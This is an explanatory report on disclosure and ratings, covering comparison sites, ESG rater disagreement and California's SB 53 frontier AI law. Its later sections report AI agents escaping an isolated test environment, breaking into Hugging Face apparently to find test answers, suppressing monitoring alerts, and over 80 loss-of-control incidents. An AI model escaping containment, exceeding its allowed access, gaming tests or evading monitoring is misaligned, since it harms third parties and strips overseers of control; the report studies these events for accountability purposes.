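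The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) studied comparison sites in its 2017 report *Digital comparison tools*, looking closely at home insurance, energy, broadband, flights and credit cards. It concluded that the sites mostly helped people, by saving them time and making suppliers compete. It asked sites to be clear about how they make money, how much of the market they show and how they order the results, but it did not propose to ban commissions.

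The CMA then acted against particular companies. In 2019 six hotel booking sites, including Expedia and Booking.com, promised to tell customers when a hotel's commission had affected its place in the results. Customers may ignore this notice, as they do other disclosures, but it at least appears on the page where they choose a hotel.

The other case concerned contracts in which ComparetheMarket forbade many home insurers to offer lower prices on competing sites, which would have made it pointless for shoppers to check a second site. The CMA fined the company £17.9 million in 2020. The Competition Appeal Tribunal overturned the decision in 2022 because it thought the CMA had not proved that the contracts harmed competition.

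One alternative is a neutral comparison that no seller pays for. The US government runs a free website where older people can compare the private drug insurance plans available through Medicare. In *Comparison Friction*, Kling, Mullainathan and colleagues (2012) tested how much such a comparison helped by sending letters to two randomly chosen groups. Letters to one group gave the website's address, while letters to the other used the same public information to show each person what their drugs would cost under their current plan and how much they could save by switching to the cheapest.

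Of the people who got the comparison, 28% changed plans, compared with 17% of those who got only the address. The predicted cost of the average person's plan was also about $100 a year lower in the comparison group, or roughly 5%. Some of that saving probably came from people who would have switched anyway but chose better plans with the comparison. Otherwise, the extra 11 people in every hundred who switched would each have had to save about $900.

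The government's website took no commissions that could distort it, yet many people who knew about it were still overpaying. Removing sellers' money from a comparison doesn't ensure that people will use it. Commercial sites spend part of their commissions on advertising that brings in millions of shoppers, so a neutral service needs funding to reach people as well as to compile the facts. In this trial, a letter was enough because it included the completed calculations.

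## Does more disclosure make raters agree? Corporate sustainability ratings

Corporate sustainability ratings, usually called ESG ratings, grade a company on environmental, social and governance matters, such as its carbon emissions, its treatment of workers and the independence of its board. A borrower eventually repays its debts or defaults, and a shopper can check which insurance policy was cheaper, but no comparable outcome shows whether a company deserved its ESG rating. Credit rating agencies mostly agree with one another, while ESG raters often disagree, and they seem to disagree more when a company discloses more.

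### What ESG raters sell

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) dates the first ESG rating agency to 1983. Its early customers were specialised investors, including religious organisations. By 2020, more than 3,000 investors with over $100 trillion between them had promised to consider ESG information. Large financial companies bought many of the early raters, and Moody's and S&P each bought one in 2019. *Peer Groups Matter* (2026) puts the number of raters worldwide at more than 140 by 2022.

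Corporate sustainability ratings are now sold under two business models. Berg and colleagues describe one in which investors pay and the rated companies don't, so a company can't shop around for a lenient rater. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024) describes another, in which companies buy ratings to assess their own risks and opportunities.

The raters also have different aims. Pajuste (2019), in *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of the Beholder?*, notes that MSCI aims to measure how well a company can withstand long-term financial risks, while FTSE Russell presents its ratings as supporting the United Nations' development goals. An oil company with good flood defences might deserve a high score for resilience and a low one for its effect on the climate.

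### How much they disagree

Berg and colleagues compared the sustainability (ESG) ratings that six leading agencies gave to the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlation between two agencies' ratings averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, compared with 0.99 for credit ratings. At the average correlation, one ESG agency's scores account for about 29% of the variation in another's (the correlation squared), compared with 98% for credit ratings. A company in one ESG rater's top tenth could be below average for another.

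The raters agreed least about governance, where the average correlation was 0.30, even though anyone can look up many of the facts about a company's board. For example, whether the same person chairs the board and runs the company is a yes-or-no question, but the scores of the two raters that covered it correlated at only 0.59. Some pairs of raters tended to reach opposite conclusions on lobbying and indigenous rights.

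### One company, two scores

Suppose two raters examine the same mining company. Few of its staff leave, though many have sued it. It uses water carefully but lobbies heavily against environmental laws. The invented scores below show how far above or below average each rater places the company.

| | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Labour practices | +30, judging by staff turnover | −20, judging by lawsuits |
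| Water | +10 | +10 |
| Lobbying | Not covered | −30 |
| Weights | Labour 50%, water 50% | Labour 50%, water 30%, lobbying 20% |
| Overall score | +20 | −13 |

The 33-point gap has three causes. Scope, meaning what each rater covers, accounts for 6 points, because only Rater B counts lobbying (20% of 30). Measurement accounts for 25 points. We can isolate it by giving both raters the same weights for the topics they share, halfway between their own (50% for labour and 40% for water). At those weights, their 50-point disagreement about labour adds 25 points to the gap. The remaining 2 points come from the different weights they give to water.

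Berg and colleagues broke down the disagreement between every pair of raters, with the mining company Barrick Gold as their worked example. They sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and estimated how much weight each agency gave to each category. Their estimates explained 79% to 99% of the variation in the original ratings. On average, measurement contributed 56% of the disagreement, scope 38% and weights 6%, so making all the raters use the same weights would do little to reduce it.

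The exact split depends on how the researchers sorted the indicators. If they had matched only identical ones, they would have found no overlap between raters and attributed all the disagreement to scope. With another statistical method, scope mattered as much as measurement. Weights still played a minor part, so that finding is firmer than the 56% attributed to measurement.

The MSCI and KLD ratings suggest that shared data would help raters agree. MSCI bought KLD in 2010, and the two ratings probably drew on much the same information. Differences in measurement accounted for only 17% of the disagreement between them.

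Some of the measurement differences reflect a halo effect. A company that scores well with a rater in one category tends to score well with that rater in others, even after allowing for how good the company is overall and in each category. This effect explains about 15% of the variation in category scores. It may arise because each analyst covers a set of companies and forms a general opinion of each. Some raters also won't give a good score on any question that a company leaves blank, much as Leapfrog allegedly marked down hospitals that didn't fill in its survey.

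### Why more facts can widen the gap

Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2019), in *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?*, found that raters agree less about companies that publish more.

One possible explanation is that a rater with few facts about a company falls back on the average for its industry. Suppose each rater mixes that average with its own reading of the company's data, and gives its own reading a weight *k* that grows as the company discloses more:

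score = (1 − *k*) × industry average + *k* × own reading.

A mining company had twelve injuries last year, up from eight, but fewer per worker than its competitors. The industry average score is 50. One rater looks at the trend and would score the full data at 20, while another compares the company with its competitors and would score the same data at 80. If the company discloses little and *k* is 0.2, they give it 44 and 56. If it discloses a lot and *k* is 0.8, they give it 26 and 74. The gap grows from 12 points to 48, although both raters are honest and careful.

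More data should bring credit raters closer together, because they are all estimating the same thing and more data reduces their errors. But no later event like a default can settle which of the two injury raters was right. The published article, *Why is corporate virtue in the eye of the beholder?*, also reports that raters disagree more about outcomes than about policies, which fits this explanation. Raters can more easily agree that a company has a safety policy than on whether twelve injuries is a good result.

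### Do companies that disclose more differ in other ways?

Companies that disclose a lot may be harder to rate for other reasons, so disclosure could accompany disagreement among raters without causing it. These companies are probably larger and have more varied businesses. A company may also publish more after a scandal, and raters might judge the scandal differently regardless of what the company published.

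Christensen and colleagues dealt with this in two ways in their 2022 published version. They compared each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between companies, such as industry, but not the effect of a scandal. They also used laws that forced companies to disclose, and compared the change in disagreement about those companies with the change for others. Disagreement rose with disclosure in both tests. The laws provide better evidence because a company can't choose when a government acts. Some doubt remains, since governments may pass such laws just when investors are becoming more interested in ESG, and raters may change their methods at the same time.

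The finding concerns the amount of disclosure, but its form may matter too. Companies have been reporting under competing standards, many of them voluntary, and Berg and colleagues think harmonising these reports would give raters a more reliable basis for their ratings. A law that made every mine report injuries per million hours worked might reduce disagreement, even if a law that only produced longer reports increased it. Even then, as in the injury example, raters could agree on the figures and disagree about what counts as good.

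### Six scores to choose from

A company that gets six different scores can ignore them all or quote the best. Suppose that every pair of raters correlates at 0.54, that scores follow a normal distribution, and that a company is exactly average on whatever the raters have in common. Its six scores will then scatter around the average with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.68. The highest of six independent draws is typically 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, so the company's best score will be about

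0.68 × 1.27 ≈ 0.86

above average, on a scale where all companies' scores have a standard deviation of 1. A thoroughly average company can therefore expect one rater to place it ahead of about 80% of companies. Another will probably place it behind 80%, and a campaign group can quote that one.

If managers reduce staff turnover, Rater A will notice but Rater B won't. Berg and colleagues warn that such mixed signals weaken the incentive to improve, and that a chief executive whose bonus depends on one rater's score may neglect whatever that rater leaves out. Disagreement also gives a reluctant company an excuse not to improve. Ratings can still influence companies, though, since those that got poor first grades from KLD later cleaned up more than others.

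Variety in ratings can also be useful, because an investor who cares mostly about the climate needs a different rating from one who cares mostly about labour rights. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that existing ESG scores contain useful information, especially about share returns. They also oppose standardising the ratings, because that would fix an imperfect measure in place, make it easier for companies to manipulate and discourage anyone from improving it. Law schools had similar problems with a single dominant ranking.

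Combining several ratings might bring that information out. If six raters measured the same quality with independent errors, and each pair's scores correlated at 0.54, a single rater's scores would correlate with the truth at about 0.73 and the average of all six at about 0.94. However, the halo effect means that ESG raters' errors aren't simply random. The raters also aren't all measuring the same quality, so an average of their ratings may not describe anything an investor cares about.

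Variety among ratings is easiest to defend when raters differ in scope and weights, as long as investors can see the methods and choose a rater that shares their priorities. Some differences in measurement are also defensible, such as whether turnover or lawsuits better reveal how a company treats its staff. But if two raters disagree about whether one person holds two jobs, at least one of them is wrong. The pessimistic view fits these ratings better, because measurement seems to have been the largest source of disagreement and customers often couldn't see how raters measured companies.

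### What the EU now requires of raters

The EU's regulation began to apply on 2 July 2026. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which already supervised credit rating agencies, authorises ESG raters and can inspect and fine them. Each rater must publish, among other things:

- where its data come from and how it estimates missing figures
- which topics it covers, and the weights it uses if it combines environmental, social and governance scores
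- whether it is assessing the risks to a company, the company's effect on the world, or both
- who owns it, how it makes money and its main conflicts of interest.

The European Union also requires raters to give customers and rated companies more detail, including the main indicators behind each score and any known weaknesses in the method, though raters can still withhold trade secrets. They may not sell consulting, audit accounts or issue credit ratings from the same legal entity, so a group like Moody's has to keep its ESG and credit ratings in separate companies. Coffee's account of Arthur Andersen suggests the ban on consulting is sensible, although a separate company in the same group may still have an interest in pleasing the client.

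A rater must also notify a company at least two working days before rating it for the first time. The company can ask to see the data and point out factual errors, but it has no right to influence the method or the result. This should catch some simple mistakes, such as an error about who chairs the board.

The regulation bars ESMA, the European Commission and national authorities from interfering with the content of ratings or the methods behind them, on the grounds that varied methods serve different users and encourage competition. Raters don't have to use common indicators or show that their scores predict anything. Berg and colleagues had suggested making raters map their data to a shared set of categories, so that an investor could replace one rater's measure of water use, for example, with another's. The EU asks raters only whether their topics match those in the EU's reporting standards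 for companies.

The public can now see the weights and scope of a rating. Differences in scope cause more of the disagreement between raters than differences in weights, which cause little. Most of the detail about measurement goes to customers and rated companies. A researcher or campaign group without a subscription gets an overview, which may not explain why two raters scored the same company so differently.

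Nonprofits that publish free ratings for non-commercial purposes are exempt, as are academics and journalists. A nonprofit loses the exemption if it charges companies to be rated or charges users for access to its ratings.

It is too early to know what the rules have achieved. According to ESMA's *ESG Rating Providers*, medium-sized and large raters already in the market had until 2 November 2026 to apply for authorisation, and they can keep operating until ESMA decides. ESMA has 25 working days to check that an application is complete and usually another 90 to rule on it, so some raters may wait until spring 2027. In Britain, raters will need authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority only from 29 June 2028, under final rules published on 3 November, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA brings ESG ratings providers under scope for first time* (2026).

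The European Commission must evaluate the regulation by January 2029, including whether letting raters choose their own methods has helped make ratings better and more reliable. Raters may well still disagree as much as they do now, because the law doesn't require them to agree. A fairer test would be whether an investor with two conflicting scores can work out which facts or priorities caused the difference.

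## What frontier AI laws make public, and what watchdogs have done with it

ESG raters often disagree because nobody has settled what makes a good company. Recent laws on frontier AI avoid part of this problem by requiring each developer to publish its own safety rules and then holding it to them. An outsider can check whether a developer followed its rules without deciding how safe a model should be. The Midas Project, an American nonprofit watchdog, did this in February and September 2026, and both times accused OpenAI of breaking the law.

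### What developers have to write

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, was the first American law to regulate frontier developers, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing the more demanding SB 1047. Its main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law deals with catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

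Each of these companies must publish a safety framework with its rules for assessing and limiting such risks. In it, the company must explain, among other things, how it decides that a model has become dangerous, what precautions it then takes and how it protects the model from theft. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must also summarise its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers mostly put this in a system card, a report published with the model that describes its tests, risks and safeguards. They can black out trade secrets and security details but must say what kind of information they removed and why.

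Other information goes only to officials. A developer must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models its staff use, which may be more capable than anything it sells. It must also report "critical safety incidents" to the office. The state's public records law doesn't cover these reports, so a newspaper can't sue for them as *Newsday* sued for surgeons' death rates. From 2027 the public will get an anonymised yearly summary.

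New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow a similar pattern. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In Europe the binding law is the AI Act, and a voluntary code of practice gives developers a way to show that they comply with it. The main differences between California, New York and the EU are these:

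| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Main targets | Models above 10²⁶ operations, revenue above $500 million | Much the same companies | Models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| What the public sees | The framework and a report on each new model | The framework and a report on each new model | Summaries, where publishing them helps to reduce the risks |
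| What only officials see | Incident reports and risks from internal use | Incident reports, among other things | The full framework, full model reports and incident reports |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

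European officials get fuller documents than Californian officials and can impose much larger fines. But European campaign groups may see only a summary, while California gives watchdogs more information. This public access matters more if outsiders are expected to do some of the checking than if regulators have the staff to do it themselves.

### Bound by its own rules

SB 53 lets a company choose its own tests and precautions, then requires the company to follow them. It sets no required level of safety for a model. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune. The company may change its framework, but it must publish any important change within 30 days and give its reasons. The law also forbids it to mislead the public about whether it is complying.

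This is a big improvement on a voluntary promise for a watchdog. The residents of Northfield needed a safety limit from a state agency before they could say that Sheldahl's emissions were too high. Someone checking an AI developer can compare the standard in one of the company's documents with the conduct described in another, without knowing much about how to build a model.

One weakness of this arrangement is that precise promises are easier to break than vague ones. Suppose one company promises to score every new model from one to three for the risk of losing control of it, and another promises to consider loss of control "where appropriate". If both then release a model without mentioning that risk, a watchdog can show only that the first broke its promise. Every successful complaint therefore gives other companies' lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording. The regulator could counter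 this by requiring detail. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes how detailed frameworks should be as one of the early choices facing California.

The fines are also small for companies of this size. The maximum for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. If finishing a risk assessment would delay a release by a week and cost $10 million in sales, a company that thought only about the fine would skip the assessment even if it were certain to be caught. Most of the pressure has to come from what customers, investors, staff or politicians do when they learn of a violation.

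Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty under SB 53, whereas Proposition 65 also lets private citizens sue. A watchdog that finds an SB 53 violation can publish it and complain to the attorney general, but then has to wait for a decision on whether to sue.

### The February complaint

The Midas Project tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, and breaches of them, on a website called Watchtower. In early February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) covers the dispute that followed.

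The watchdog based its argument on two of OpenAI's own documents. The first, the Preparedness Framework, sorts models by how dangerous their abilities are and lists the safeguards each level requires. A model with "High" ability in cybersecurity needs safeguards against misalignment, the risk that it might deceive its developers, hide what it can do or sabotage safety research. The second was the model's system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, in which OpenAI wrote that this was the first release it was treating as High in cybersecurity and that it was "activating the associated safeguards". The Midas Project concluded that the safeguards OpenAI described did not include the ones required against misalignment.

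OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It said the watchdog had misread the framework, though it also called the wording ambiguous. OpenAI reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when a model combines High cybersecurity ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and the system card included a statement to clarify this. A spokesperson said GPT-5.3-Codex had gone through the full testing and governance process and hadn't shown long-range autonomy, based on indirect tests and the opinion of internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for such autonomy and was working on better ones.

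Critics weren't persuaded. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had ranked first in public tests of how well models complete tasks on their own, so the company couldn't be sure this one lacked autonomy. The group argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have rewritten it before the release.

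That last point is the critics' strongest, because a rule does little to constrain a company that can decide what it means in the same document that announces the product. OpenAI also seems to have treated uncertainty differently in the two parts of its test. It classed the model as High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but assumed that the model fell short on autonomy, where it also lacked definitive evidence. The system card even describes the model as suited to "long-running tasks", though it adds that users can steer the model as it works, which is different from having it work unsupervised for a week.

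Still, the dispute was over what a sentence meant, and a court might have accepted OpenAI's reading. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* later used the case to argue that companies' commitments give way when they conflict with releasing a product. It also criticized developers for writing the standards and grading themselves against them.

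### The missing risk tiers

The second complaint needed less interpretation. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet the new law's requirements. It promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk and put the model in one of three tiers for each, with different precautions for each tier. The four were:

- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
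- harmful manipulation of people
- loss of control.

OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June 2026, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in early September. None of the system cards gave a tier for any of the four risks, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The Midas Project accused the company of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year, and three violations would cost it at most $3 million.

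OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied. It told Fortune that it invests heavily in evaluating new risks and developing safeguards, and shares its findings in system cards and frameworks. It described its older Preparedness Framework as "the foundation of our approach to managing the most serious risks from advanced AI". It said the newer document explains how the company's practices align with particular legal requirements.

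OpenAI had assessed both GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under the older framework, and had given Astra its highest rating for cybersecurity, "critical". That is a serious warning for a developer to publish about its own product, and readers of the system card would have learned more from it than from many tiers. But the older framework has no category for loss of control, and OpenAI's reply doesn't explain where readers were supposed to find the assessment of that risk.

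OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them. Outsiders can't tell whether a company skipped an assessment or did it and didn't publish it. The first would suggest a safety failure, while the second might only be a gap in the paperwork. A regulator could find out which happened by asking for the internal documents, but a watchdog can only report that the published ones don't match.

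Both complaints reached a national business magazine within days or weeks of a release, so the Midas Project did get someone to read documents that few people would otherwise have compared. Evidence that the complaints hurt OpenAI is harder to find. The attorney general doesn't appear to have announced a case under SB 53 in response to either one, and OpenAI released two more models without tiers in the months between publishing its new framework and launching Astra. The complaints in China's Weibo experiment involved a clear legal limit and plants that could comply cheaply. The September complaint came closer to those conditions than the February one, since adding four tiers to a system card takes little work if the company has already done the assessments.

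### The break-in that SB 53 didn't cover

A far more serious event occurred between the two complaints. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a testing environment that was supposed to be isolated, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They were apparently looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, and they gained access to five customer datasets. OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days after it began, and announced it on 21 July.

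After the break-in, the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex looked less technical. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026) reported that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly put in place its safeguards against misalignment for models used on a large scale inside the company, and recalled that the same safeguards had been at issue in February. The break-in involved different models in a test environment, so it doesn't prove that the February complaint was right. But because of the watchdog's earlier work, journalists could show within days that somebody had raised the question before.

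SB 53 itself turned out to be of little use. California officials said that the break-in didn't reach the law's threshold for reporting, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The reason probably lies in how the law defines a critical safety incident. There are four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and death or injury results
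- a catastrophic risk actually causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Hundreds of agents had escaped and attacked another company, but nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth kind comes closest to fitting, but officials would have had to decide that the agents had deceived OpenAI and that this made a catastrophe materially more likely, and both points are debatable.

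Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Pho that choosing the narrower law had been a mistake. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report incidents that raised the risk of serious harm, including a model acting on its own in ways no user had asked for. This requirement would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face. The European code might also cover such an attack, since it requires developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches, but it is less clear whether the code applies to an experimental model that nobody in Europe can buy.

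With a lower threshold, officials would have learned more than the public, because any report OpenAI had to make about the break-in would have gone confidentially to the Office of Emergency Services. The public learned about it sooner because the victim, another technology company, noticed the intrusion and could say who was responsible.

### Regulators turn to older laws

Officials in other states reacted without any frontier AI law. The attorneys general of fifteen states, none of them California, New York or Illinois, sent OpenAI a joint letter, which the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* summarises. They told the company to keep all documents about the incident and to make sure that nobody retaliated against employees who reported illegal or harmful conduct. They also demanded that it stop the kind of testing that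 had led to the breach until it could show that such testing was safe. They thought OpenAI might have broken ordinary consumer protection and data privacy laws.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on the 30th. On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco. His announcement of the case, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards needed to protect the public.

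The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two legal grounds on its first page: the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which protects rights shared by a whole community. The complaint's introduction doesn't mention SB 53 or the Midas Project. SB 53 could still play a part, because breaking another law can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

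Bonta's choice makes sense because SB 53 provides only for fines, while the older laws let him ask a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models and to give up any profits from the practices he objects to. Fines under the older laws are much lower, at $2,500 per violation per defendant, so it would take 400 violations to match one maximum penalty under SB 53. But a court order restricting OpenAI's testing would cost the company far more than either fine.

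Some of the lawsuit's reasoning is still close to the watchdog's. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled people by assuring them that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments. Bonta and the Midas Project both judge the company's conduct against its published statements and allege that it fell short. We can't tell from this resemblance whether the watchdog influenced the state's lawyers, since comparing a company's words with its deeds is the usual way to argue that it misled people.

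The older Unfair Competition Law can punish a misleading safety claim, but a company can avoid making one by saying nothing. SB 53 removes that option by requiring large developers to publish a framework and to report on each model. The Unfair Competition Law can then be used to enforce what they say.

In November 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen and three other organisations also prepared their own suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same law. The introduction to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents in which AI agents tried to break into a university's digital library, got into an Australian health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The footnotes for these incidents cite reporting by the *New York Times*, the BBC and ABC News rather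 than filings under SB 53. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs under this law generally have to show that they lost money or property.

### More than 80 incidents, and 27 that the public could read about

The most important allegation for anyone who studies published documents is that OpenAI did not disclose most of the times it lost control of its agents. Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that this happened more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27. If both figures are right, someone who had read everything OpenAI published would have known about at most a third of the incidents.

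OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the lawsuit seemed to single out his company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports his statement, which describes "an extensive and transparent effort" since the break-in to understand and deal with misaligned behaviour. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents act against the company's instructions or goals. He added that the company took misalignment seriously and would keep working constructively with the attorney general on practical safety standards for the whole industry. In the passages Boone quotes, he neither disputes the two figures nor explains the gap between them.

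The two numbers may differ for innocent reasons. OpenAI may have published the serious incidents and left out dozens in which an agent briefly did something odd and harmed nobody. The numbers may also rest on different definitions. Duball reports a third count in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. By 30 September, OpenAI had notified 100 outside organisations because its models had got past their security or affected their websites or services. One incident can lead to several notices, so that count fits either total. Without an agreed definition of an incident, an outsider can't say which number to use.

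The true total might also be higher than 80. Bonta alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI can count only the incidents it has noticed, and it did not notice the attack on Hugging Face until Hugging Face called.

A gap like this can lead a rater to favor developers that disclose less. Suppose one developer has 30 incidents and publishes them all, while another has 80 and publishes 27. A ranking based on published incidents would place the second developer ahead, even though it lost control of its agents more than twice as often. The ranking would also give the first developer a reason to publish less.

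Hospital bills exposed the falls that nursing homes had left out of their reports, and the nearest equivalent for AI incidents is a list from victims. Suppose, with invented numbers, that outside organisations independently report 12 incidents and that 9 of these also appear among the 27 a company has published. The company has then disclosed three-quarters of the incidents on the victims' list. If it has disclosed the same share of all its incidents, the total is

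27 ÷ 0.75 = 36.

But a company is much more likely to publish an incident that a victim already knows about than one that nobody outside noticed, so it has probably disclosed less than three-quarters of the rest, which would put the true total above 36. Even an outsider who used this method carefully could undercount incidents by a factor of two, which would favour the company.

It took a subpoena to get closer to the truth. Employees might also have revealed it, as they did in many corporate frauds. SB 53 protects staff who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but not staff who tell an outside evaluator. Duball describes reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One said they had been the company's contact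 with two evaluators, Redwood Research and METR, which investigated the break-in. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures and broken the trust their work required. Whoever was right, the dismissals may deter other employees from talking to outside evaluators.

The lawsuit could discourage openness in another way. Bonta's evidence includes material that OpenAI chose to publish, such as an October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and a later research paper finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Using a company's own admissions against it is normal in court, but a rival that had made the same discoveries and kept quiet would have given the state less evidence. Company lawyers may well conclude that it is safer not to publish. This is a good argument for making disclosure compulsory,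 since a law can require cautious companies to publish what OpenAI volunteered.

### Proposals to strengthen SB 53

A month after the break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, saying the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had opposed SB 53 before it passed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On 14 September, the day Fortune reported the complaint about missing tiers, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also called for federal regulation and for government help arranging a treaty with China to slow AI development.

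This may be sincere alarm or an attempt to shape rules that were coming anyway. Either way, it suggests that the break-in put more pressure on the company than two watchdog complaints had. Similarly, Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory after the Bhopal disaster. A frightening event can change a law in a way that carefully comparing documents seldom does, though someone still has to know which part of the law failed.

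The Carnegie report makes the fullest case for building on SB 53 instead of replacing it. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, whose co-authors include Ziosi, also worked on the earlier report to Governor Newsom that proposed a policy of "trust but verify". Under this policy, developers design their own precautions and publish evidence about them, and government bodies check what they say. Singer and his co-authors argue that AI changes too fast for lawmakers to be sure which detailed rules would work, but that waiting for certainty could leave society exposed, so lawmakers can act in the meantime by passing a law that produces evidence. The American Enterprise Institute similarly calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that moves faster than detailed rules.

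So far California has trusted AI companies more than it has verified their claims. Ziosi wants the state to increase the number of people and organisations able to evaluate models, and to make sure that government learns enough about serious incidents. The report also recommends that the state prepare for AI systems that take over AI research and improve themselves. It lists how to sort incident reports among the state's early decisions, and this will matter more if a lower reporting threshold brings in hundreds of them.

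People with the right skills are scarce, and the companies want them too. By the time the Carnegie report appeared, one of its authors had moved to Anthropic and a member of its advisory group to OpenAI. Another author had joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. These moves don't discredit the report, and the state needs such people. But Arthur Andersen's partners also knew their client's business well, and a regulator that competes with developers for the same experts may struggle to stay independent of those developers.

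Most of these changes would help officials more than watchdogs. California could help watchdogs by requiring every large developer to publish how many times it lost control of a model, using a common definition, even if the details stayed confidential. Companies could reasonably object that a bare count would punish those with the best monitoring, because they would detect more incidents. The state could partly answer that objection by also requiring them to publish how many hours of testing the count covered and how many incidents outsiders noticed first, since a low count is less reassuring if outsiders noticed most of the incidents before the developer did.

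## Do AI developers respond to safety and transparency indexes?

The Midas Project checks developers against their own promises, while index makers compare developers with one another, as the NRDC did with factories. A company that keeps every promise in a vague safety framework can therefore still score poorly on an index. Two of these indexes have now appeared several times, so researchers can examine whether companies change after seeing their scores.

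### Seven experts and a letter grade

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), now in its fourth edition, grades nine AI developers. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. For the Summer 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence from company documents, news reports, benchmark results and a 35-question survey. They sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Existential safety covers a company's plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human ability. Seven outside experts then graded the domains they knew about, from A+ to F. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get each company's overall score.

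Reviewers decide for themselves how much each indicator matters. Suppose a company deserves an A (4.0) for its benchmark results and an F (0) for its record of serious incidents. A reviewer who weights the benchmarks at 70% would give it 2.8, a B−, while one who weights them at 30% would give it 1.2, a D. Their published average would be 2.0, a C. Because the institute keeps individual grades confidential, readers can't tell whether the reviewers all found a company mediocre or disagreed about it.

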